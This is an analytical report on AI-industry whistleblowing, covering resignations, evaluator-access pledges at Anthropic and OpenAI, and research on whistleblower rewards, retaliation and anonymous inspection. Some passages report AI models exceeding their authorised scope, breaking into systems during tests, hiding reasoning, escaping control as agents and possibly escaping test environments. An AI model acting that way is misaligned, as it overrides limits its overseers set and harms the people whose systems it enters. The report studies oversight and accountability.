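OpenAI had already decided to delay the release of GPT-6.1 Astra when The Wall Street Journal reported on it. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns inside the company, so they probably did more than the Journal to delay the release. The publicity may still matter later, because OpenAI would now have to explain why it was releasing the model after all.

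The Journal also reported that Google's Gemini had broken into systems during a test. Google has itself disclosed such incidents, so the newspaper is not the only source for the central claim. A regulator or an injured company could use these disclosures as evidence, but they do not commit Google to any particular safeguard.

### Equity, anonymity and first-hand knowledge

People who risk or give up money to speak out are more likely to be sincere, though this doesn't make their predictions more accurate. Coxon left Anthropic about two months before any of his shares would have vested, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024.

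The Standard (2026) carried an AFP report that Coxon still owned a stake in OpenAI, which a stock-market listing could make very valuable. At a Stanford event in November, he called the stake "blood money" and explained why he had kept it: "I like money, bro." People mocked him online, and a few days later he promised to donate the stake's full value to AI safety organisations.

The equity gave him mixed incentives. He wants AI companies to refuse *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors. If they refused, OpenAI would probably be worth less. But investors might read his warning as a sign that OpenAI's models are powerful, and pay more for its shares.

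Readers cannot assess an anonymous source this way. They do not know which of Axios's sources own shares, which ran the tests and which heard about them from a colleague. The number of sources can also mislead. If 20 of them had attended the same briefing about one test, they would provide evidence of only one test. A careful reporter asks each source what they saw, but readers have to trust that this happened.

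Claims about the present are easier to check than predictions. Someone with access to the logs could find out whether a model hid its reasoning in a particular test, but not whether AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Coxon wrote. His prediction may deserve attention because he helped build these systems, but he can't know from his expertise in pretraining how governments, rival companies or future safeguards will affect the outcome.

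### Are the warnings promotion?

Landymore writes in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that AI resignations are often "self-exonerating advertisements" for the person leaving or their next start-up. He was writing about Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team until February 2026. Sharma's farewell letter warned that "the world is in peril" and that staff faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, but gave few specifics. PC Gamer joked in *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* that his stock might have just vested.

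Sharma had no obvious product to advertise, since he hoped to study poetry. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because his letter gave outsiders almost nothing to investigate. But an employee may also be vague because of a confidentiality agreement. A former tester might feel free to write that a company had ignored its values, but fear a lawsuit for naming the test it skipped. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the writer of a vague letter has strong evidence or none. The tester could give the details to a regulator in confidence and still publish a vague letter.

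Sceptics also suspect the companies of using warnings as marketing, because talk of dangerous AI can make a product sound powerful. Coxon insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", but the companies' setbacks are better evidence of that. OpenAI put off a release, and California is using the company's admissions about losing control of its agents in a lawsuit against it.

Companies could benefit from the remedies, and Zarkesh expects each one to prefer rules that suit its own position. OpenAI has published figures on its models' *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and he suspects the company may favour a pacing agreement based on that measure. He still considers the publication an act of good faith, because AI companies guard such figures closely and OpenAI had no assurance that its rivals would publish theirs.

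Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia at the time, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". He argued that an unsafe laboratory should shut down, and that companies already face civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. Nvidia supplies most of the chips for training these models, so Huang had an interest in opposing a slowdown. California's lawsuit shows he was right that existing law can apply, but the state did not sue until four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

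### The pledges to admit evaluators

In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access could check some of what former employees and anonymous sources have alleged.

Anthropic began carrying out its promise on 15 October, when it announced that six METR researchers would have company computers, office space and internal tools. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. In the table, Anthropic's terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and OpenAI's come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

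| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Selected models, data and records for each assessment |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk | Limited to certain staff, with no access to the company's Slack messages |
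| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo must accept some redactions and usually needs OpenAI's confirmation before using what staff tell it. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models |

Anthropic's rule on contact with staff tells employees in advance what they may share with an assessor, which addresses a problem that the three dismissed OpenAI researchers had raised. But the permission still comes from the company, and SB 53 does not protect a report to METR, so an employee would be safer taking evidence of a violation to the attorney general as well.

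OpenAI's agreements fall short of what Altman promised. Apollo's team of six will work there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will examine one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. None of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. All three dismissed researchers called this a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he saw assessors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, after Altman had promised far more. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company plans further embedded work.

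Anthropic's arrangement also has limits. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell, a security executive, who argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared METR's team to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get bigger teams, rotating staff and a process refined over decades.

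Redactions can also leave outsiders unable to check a conclusion. In a separate project, METR received internal data from Anthropic over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei called for a slowdown while the study was under way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made its work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said the redacted details could help other companies speed up.

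Not all of METR's findings have supported the people raising alarms. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that METR questioned the methods in one of Anthropic's risk reports but agreed that the risk was low.

### Could anyone enforce the pledges?

OpenAI's narrow duty to give Apollo the records it promised may already be binding, because Apollo could have a contract claim if OpenAI withheld them. The public could not bring that claim, and Apollo might hesitate to sue a company whose cooperation it needs for future work. No known law requires either company to keep admitting evaluators after the current agreements end.

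SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes their use of outside assessors. If Anthropic included its promise of access for METR in that framework, California could seek a penalty if the company broke the promise while it remained in the text. This gives companies a reason to put such promises in other documents. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on models Anthropic uses only internally.

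Both companies say they want legislation. In September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and supported two California bills on independent assessment, SB 813 and AB 1405, in Lehane's post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Amodei's November proposal would require companies to admit embedded evaluators and would let regulators block the training or release of a model, a power resembling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's control over Millstone. But a draft federal bill that leaked from Anthropic would also have overridden significant parts of state law, and Calvin argued that the bill made it very hard for the government to block a dangerous system. Amodei replied publicly and at length, pointing to costly choices such as supporting SB 53 and delaying Anthropic's Mythos model.

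### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

OpenAI says it has carried out part of the accord. It said its November agreements with the four assessors supported its commitment under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, but it did not mention Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access. This suggests that a weak agreement can do harm by giving a company an easier standard to meet. Without the accord, though, OpenAI might not have signed any agreements.

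No public steps have made the accord enforceable, and its terms set no penalty for a company that abandons it. A company that falsely claimed to comply would take a greater legal risk. State attorneys general could treat the claim as a deceptive business practice, the kind of allegation they made against Meta. Anthropic, whose shares now trade publicly, could also face a securities case if it misled investors about the audits.

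## What studies show about when reporting works

The resignations and leaks of 2026 are poor evidence of how often reporting works, because the public mostly hears about warnings that became news. Researchers have studied the question using collections of cases, company records, court rulings and laboratory games. Nearly all their evidence comes from fraud and similar offences, where an investigator can often establish whether someone broke a rule.

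### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) aims to help governments design an office that receives whistleblower reports from AI companies. Beri and Baker drew the 30 cases at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, span 15 industries, and include that of John Barnett, the Boeing quality manager.

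The researchers usually spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, using interviews, news reports and academic articles. They filled in 58 fields per case, including the whistleblower's job, motives and treatment, and who received the first and last reports. When the sources did not settle a question, the researchers gave a range. For example, at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers suffered retaliation and another three may have, which gives a rate of 57 to 67 per cent.

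| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation they reported | At least 90% |
| Made their first report outside the organisation | 50% |
| Made their last report outside the organisation | At least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Suffered harm to their career | 43–57% |
| Acted at least partly from moral motives | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
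| Had fear of retaliation to overcome | 43–83% |
| Doubted that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |

The move from internal to external reports matches Ed Pierson's path at Boeing, from his general manager to the FAA.

The sample includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, so it cannot show what makes a report succeed, or even what makes someone report. Most of these whistleblowers had moral motives, but their silent colleagues may have had the same ones. The cases are also famous, which probably explains why so few of the people sought anonymity. The sample is also too small to give a precise rate of retaliation. Even in a random sample of all whistleblowers, 17 cases in 30 would be consistent with a true rate of about 39 to 73 per cent.

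Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower office. They want it to pay for useful reports, accept anonymous ones, protect its files from hackers and hire enough staff to read what it receives. They would also ban retaliation and offer witness protection to people threatened with violence, since four of the 30 had received death threats. The office could also advise employees who are unsure whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. This advice would be useful in California, where staff may not know whether SB 53 covers them.

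The 30 cases give little direct support for paying rewards, because only four of the whistleblowers used a legal procedure that could have paid them. The recommendation to pay rewards is based mainly on economic theory, laboratory experiments and the SEC's record.

### Who exposes corporate fraud?

A study can avoid some of this bias by starting with the wrongdoing instead of the whistleblower. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, began with 2,171 US shareholder lawsuits from 1996 to 2004. They kept suits against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped those that were dismissed or settled for less than $3 million. Further exclusions left 216 alleged frauds, including those at Enron and WorldCom. They then searched the news, finding about 800 articles per case, to identify who had first exposed each fraud.

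Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds. The media and regulators from outside finance exposed 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the SEC 7 per cent. When the researchers gave more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements, the media's share rose to 24 per cent. The researchers think employees did well partly because they come across evidence in their ordinary work that outsiders would have to look for.

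The employees' share is probably too low. The researchers credited whoever started a scandal, so for Enron they credited the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called the whistleblower. They would also have credited the media if an employee had secretly tipped off a reporter.

The 216 cases also leave out frauds that nobody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated that only about a third of frauds are discovered. They based this on the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen, whose clients had to hire new auditors who had good reason to examine the accounts closely.

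The most useful comparison in the earlier study suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care but 14 per cent in other industries. Health-care companies receive much of their revenue from the government, and under the False Claims Act a private person can sue over fraud against the government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for some other features of the industries. But rewards were not assigned to industries at random, so the difference may partly have other causes. For example, nurses and doctors may feel a professional duty to report.

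The study found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees had any effect. This is a weak test, because the sample ends only two years after Congress passed the Act.

### Do internal reports prevent lawsuits?

Stubben and Welch (2020) found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that companies with more internal reports later had fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts. They used nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 US public companies, supplied by NAVEX Global, which runs reporting systems for its clients. The result is evidence against the worry managers may have that a busy complaints line is a sign of a badly run company.

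The two economists gave lawsuit figures from an earlier version of the study in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They compared companies whose use of the system differed by one standard deviation, a measure of how much companies typically vary.

| Period after the reports | Difference in pending lawsuits | Difference in total settlements |
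|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% less |
| Three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% less |

If a company with a less active reporting system paid $10 million in settlements over three years, a similar company with a more active system would pay about $8 million.

Careful managers could explain both results, because they may encourage staff to report and also avoid lawsuits in other ways. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable and had stronger corporate governance. On the other hand, companies with more misconduct should have both more reports and more lawsuits, which would hide any benefit from reporting. The result is good evidence against treating a high number of reports as bad news, but it does not prove that a company could cut its legal bills by persuading staff to report more.

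More than half of the reports concerned human resources issues, such as harassment and discrimination. Workplace safety made up 8.1 per cent and accounting 0.7 per cent. Stubben and Welch list no category for dangerous products, so their findings may have little bearing on a channel for AI safety concerns.

A channel can also do harm if nothing happens to the people it exposes. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment on systems in which companies punish misconduct mildly and hesitantly. The paper concludes that such systems may make matters worse. They can also give outsiders the false impression that a company follows the rules.

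### How the SEC pays for reports

The SEC pays 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects to people who volunteer original information that leads to a successful case. If it collected $50 million, the award would be between $5 million and $15 million. The SEC announces each eligible case on its website, and the whistleblower then has 90 days to claim.

In the fiscal year ending September 2024, the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers and received about 24,980 tips. These figures don't give a success rate, because awards are usually for tips from earlier years and two people sent more than 14,000 of that year's tips.

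Beri and Baker note criticism that the whistleblower office has only 30 to 50 employees to handle this volume of tips. An understaffed office can miss a good tip among thousands of poor ones, and people who hear nothing back may stop reporting.

Some of these tips could come from AI companies. According to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the SEC created a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit in February 2025, and public distrust of AI makes whistleblowing about it more likely. But the SEC can pay only for tips about violations of securities law.

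Rewards might also deter fraud, but this is harder to measure because nobody can count the frauds that managers decided against. Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* describes research by Heemin Lee, who compared companies exposed to different whistleblower laws, including state laws that let private citizens sue over fraud against the state and share the proceeds. Lee's results suggest that rewards can help deter fraud. Companies under different laws may also differ in other ways, but the comparison is better evidence about deterrence than a list of successful awards.

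### Do rewards weaken internal reporting?

Companies often object that an employee who can earn millions from a regulator will not tell a manager first. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides the best test of this claim, using more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. During that period, rulings by three federal appeals courts increased what whistleblowers could expect to gain, but only in the districts those courts covered. The researchers could therefore compare the change in those districts with the change elsewhere.

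Whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits where rewards had risen, and the share who had first reported inside the company did not fall. But the study covered only disputes that reached a court, so it missed cases where an employee reported internally and the company fixed the problem.

The SEC's award rules encourage employees to report internally first. If they then go to the SEC within 120 days, it uses the date of their internal report when considering them for an award, and it may pay them more for having used the internal channel. According to 2021 SEC figures cited by AIWI, three-quarters of award recipients had first raised their concerns internally. But Dodd-Frank protects employees from retaliation only once they report to the SEC, which gives them a reason to go there sooner.

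Stubben and Welch report one finding that supports the companies. Accounting complaints became a smaller share of internal reports after Dodd-Frank introduced rewards in 2010. Some employees may have gone to the SEC instead, but accounting fraud may also have declined, or other complaints may have increased. The earlier version of the study found no sign that companies whose internal reporting systems were used more had either more or fewer reports to regulators.

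### What whistleblowers lose

Dey and colleagues also followed up to 1,168 whistleblowers, comparing them with people of the same gender and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same companies. The whistleblowers' annual income was up to 8.6 per cent lower, or about $6,500, over the long term. They could expect an average reward of about $140,000, enough to cover that loss for more than 21 years. The researchers estimated income from the neighbourhoods where people lived, so they could have missed pay cuts that did not lead people to move.

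This is more hopeful than what the fraud study found. Of the 17 employees Dyck and colleagues could identify, 82 per cent said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Those cases involved serious scandals at large companies, so the consequences may have been worse than usual.

Retaliation was common in the larger sample too. Whistleblowers said their employers had fired them in more than a third of cases and had not retaliated in 21 per cent. They also said companies had opened an internal investigation in only 6 per cent. These figures come from the whistleblowers' own lawsuits, and employees who sue have a reason to describe their employers' conduct unfavourably.

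Even neutral researchers can have trouble deciding what counts as retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. A researcher would have to choose between the two accounts or leave the case out.

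### Protection and false reports

If reporting protects people from dismissal, some may report misconduct that never happened. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider tested this in a laboratory experiment in *Whistleblower Protection: Theory and Experimental Evidence* (2020). Participants played employers, who could break the rules and dismiss staff; employees, who could make true or false reports; and prosecutors, who decided whether to investigate. An unproductive employee who expected to be dismissed had a reason to invent a complaint.

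The researchers compared two kinds of whistleblower protection. Employees could get *belief-based* protection just by claiming to believe that misconduct had occurred, while *fact-based* protection required stronger support for the claim. Belief-based protection produced more reports, both true and false. The false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to misconduct. Fact-based protection reduced these problems.

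An increase in true reports can lead to less enforcement. Suppose an investigation costs $1 million, and exposing real misconduct is worth $1.5 million to the public.

| | Little protection | Easy protection |
|---|---|---|
| True reports | 20 | 60 |
| False reports | 2 | 40 |
| Chance that a report is true | 91% | 60% |
| Average benefit of investigating | $1.36 million | $0.9 million |
| Is it worth the $1 million cost? | Yes | No |

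When protection is easy to get, three times as many people report truthfully, but a prosecutor who cannot tell true reports from false ones would investigate none of them. In the earlier model of when a company ignores a warning, protection raises p, the chance of exposure, but may lower q, the chance that an authority acts. The prosecutor could solve this with a quick first check, such as asking for a document that only a real witness could identify.

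SB 53, the EU directive and S. 1792 all resemble belief-based protection, because they can protect an employee who turns out to be wrong. They are stricter than the version tested in the laboratory, because a court can reject a belief that had no reasonable basis. Fact-based protection would suit AI poorly, because a tester who honestly believes that a model could help someone make a weapon may be unable to prove it before the model is released.

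Evidence from real lawsuits is more reassuring than the experiment. After rewards rose, the Justice Department investigated whistleblowers' allegations for 36.5 per cent longer on average, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the information was more valuable. The share of suits that the department joined and the share that settled each rose by about 3 per cent. If most of the extra suits had been baseless, both shares should have fallen. In an earlier version of their fraud study, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) also concluded that rewards had helped detection without increasing frivolous suits.

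But suing takes effort and usually a lawyer, which discourages people with weak claims. Sending a tip through a website takes almost no effort, and two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 tips. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how many of them succeed. If companies expect fines even when they obey the law, they have less reason to obey it.

### Inspections that hide the reporter

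Anonymity may not protect an employee if an inspector arrives the week after a report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, models a manager who threatens to punish an employee if the authority intervenes. If the authority acts only on reports, the manager can infer from any inspection that someone has reported. The paper shows that the authority can weaken the threat by sometimes acting without a report.

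Suppose 1,000 workplaces each have one employee who could report, and 5 per cent of those employees do. The authority inspects after 70 per cent of the reports, and it inspects 10 per cent of the workplaces where the employee stayed silent.

| | Employee reported | Employee stayed silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 35 | 95 | 130 |
| Not inspected | 15 | 855 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

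A manager who sees an inspector can infer the chance of a report from the first row. It is 35 ÷ 130, or about 27 per cent. In general, by Bayes' rule,

P(report | inspection) = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × s)

where b is the share of employees who report, r is the share of reports that lead to an inspection, and s is the share of silences that do. Here b = 0.05, r = 0.7 and s = 0.1. If the authority inspects only after reports, s is zero and the manager's belief jumps from 5 to 100 per cent.

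A manager may still threaten to punish the employee after any inspection. But in 95 of the 130 inspected workplaces, carrying out the threat would mean punishing someone who had stayed silent. The manager would lose a loyal employee and might be sued. When inspections follow only reports, the manager never has to carry out the threat as long as it keeps everyone quiet.

The disadvantage is that the authority carries out 130 inspections instead of 35, although the extra 95 may find problems that nobody reported. If it only wanted to keep the manager's belief below 50 per cent, it could inspect fewer workplaces, just under 4 per cent of the silent ones.

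The protection also weakens as more people report. If employees felt safer and 20 per cent of them reported, an inspection would raise the manager's belief that an employee had reported to about 64 per cent. To bring that belief back below 50 per cent, the authority would have to inspect more than 17.5 per cent of the workplaces with no report.

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), by Laura Boudreau, Sylvain Chassang and colleagues, tested a related method in a phone survey of workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so nobody could be sure that a recorded complaint was real. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5 per cent of workers to nearly 6 per cent, and reports of sexual harassment from 1.8 to nearly 7 per cent. The researchers knew how many complaints the system had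 added, so they could correct the totals. An AI company could use the same method to ask staff whether managers had told them to skip a safety test.

It would be harder at AI companies to hide that a tip prompted an inspection. There are only a few frontier developers, and perhaps five people at one of them know about a skipped test. If an official asks for that test, the managers have a short list of suspects. The official would reveal less by collecting the same records from every developer on a regular schedule. The EU AI Office could use its power to demand information for this, but SB 53 doesn't give California's attorney general an equally clear power to inspect without a suspected violation.

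### Do AI employees know and trust their channels?

Little evidence on AI staff has been published. Besides its interviews, AIWI has published a few anonymous comments, including one from an employee who found it uncomfortable even to ask about the procedures.

A survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University could show how common such unease is. It covers what concerns people might raise, what stops them, how they judge a concern and which channels they would use. In June 2026 it was still open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and AIWI plans to publish a report.

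Under the survey's privacy rules, respondents need not name their company and AIWI will not compare companies, so the results could not show whether one developer's staff trust their channel more than another's. People who have had a bad experience may also be more likely to take part, which would bias the results. AIWI checks for impostors by looking for inconsistent answers and asking about details that only insiders should know.

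*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on another study, which found that AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. A ban on retaliation would not remove that fear, because colleagues can start to think of an employee as difficult even if no manager punishes that person. Social pressure was also among the most common deterrents in the 30 case studies, where it affected at least 47 per cent of whistleblowers.

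AI developers could answer some of these questions themselves by publishing statistics on their whistleblowing cases. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies did so, while none of the leading AI developers does. AIWI also cites an EQS survey of more than 1,200 companies, in which a third of those that had lost money to misconduct said their whistleblowing channels had uncovered over 80 per cent of the damage. That figure needs more caution because EQS sells whistleblowing software and the companies were estimating their own losses.

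### From fraud to uncertain, lawful dangers

Insiders learn things in their ordinary work that outsiders would struggle to discover, and this is the finding most likely to apply to AI. Fear of retaliation probably applies too. But at least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers in the 30 case studies knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, whereas an AI tester may have seen one worrying result without knowing whether another team had already dealt with it.

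Rewards are harder to transfer to AI because they come out of penalties. If a company releases a dangerous model without breaking a law, there may be no penalty to share. Even if it does break a law, the penalty may be too small to fund an adequate reward. If whistleblowers received 10 to 30 per cent of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty, they would get $100,000 to $300,000. The average reward of $140,000 under the False Claims Act would have covered about 8 per cent of the $1.7 million in equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at OpenAI.

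Beri and Baker suggest paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage of the penalty, unless penalties are large enough to make up for a lower one. They add that the reward must stay below the penalty, because if a company paid a $1 million fine and the whistleblower received $1.2 million, the two could arrange a violation together and split the extra $200,000.

A true report is also harder to define at an AI developer than in the laboratory, where an employee who reported misconduct that had not happened was making a false claim. Suppose a tester warns about ten models, each time estimating a 10 per cent chance that the model will escape its test environment. If one escapes, the tester was about right, even though the other nine did not. A regulator that counted those nine warnings as false reports would discourage the people whose estimates were most useful. It would do better to ask whether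 the evidence justified each estimate at the time.

Lawsuits and fines are also poor measures of success for warnings about lawful risks. A warning made through a safety channel might lead a company to fix a dangerous model without any change in its legal costs. To judge whether warnings work, the company would need to record what staff warned about, what managers changed and whether later tests confirmed the danger.

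Time may also matter more at AI developers. In the 30 cases, ongoing wrongdoing with a known end typically lasted about three years, so even a slow investigation could stop some of the harm. But an AI developer can release a model within weeks of an alarming test, and if it publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies.

A government could avoid the need for a penalty by paying a fixed sum for warnings that prove useful, but someone would have to decide which warnings qualified. A panel of experts could judge the quality of the evidence without waiting for an accident. Its members would need access to the company's test results, though, and they might disagree about the danger as much as the company's staff had.
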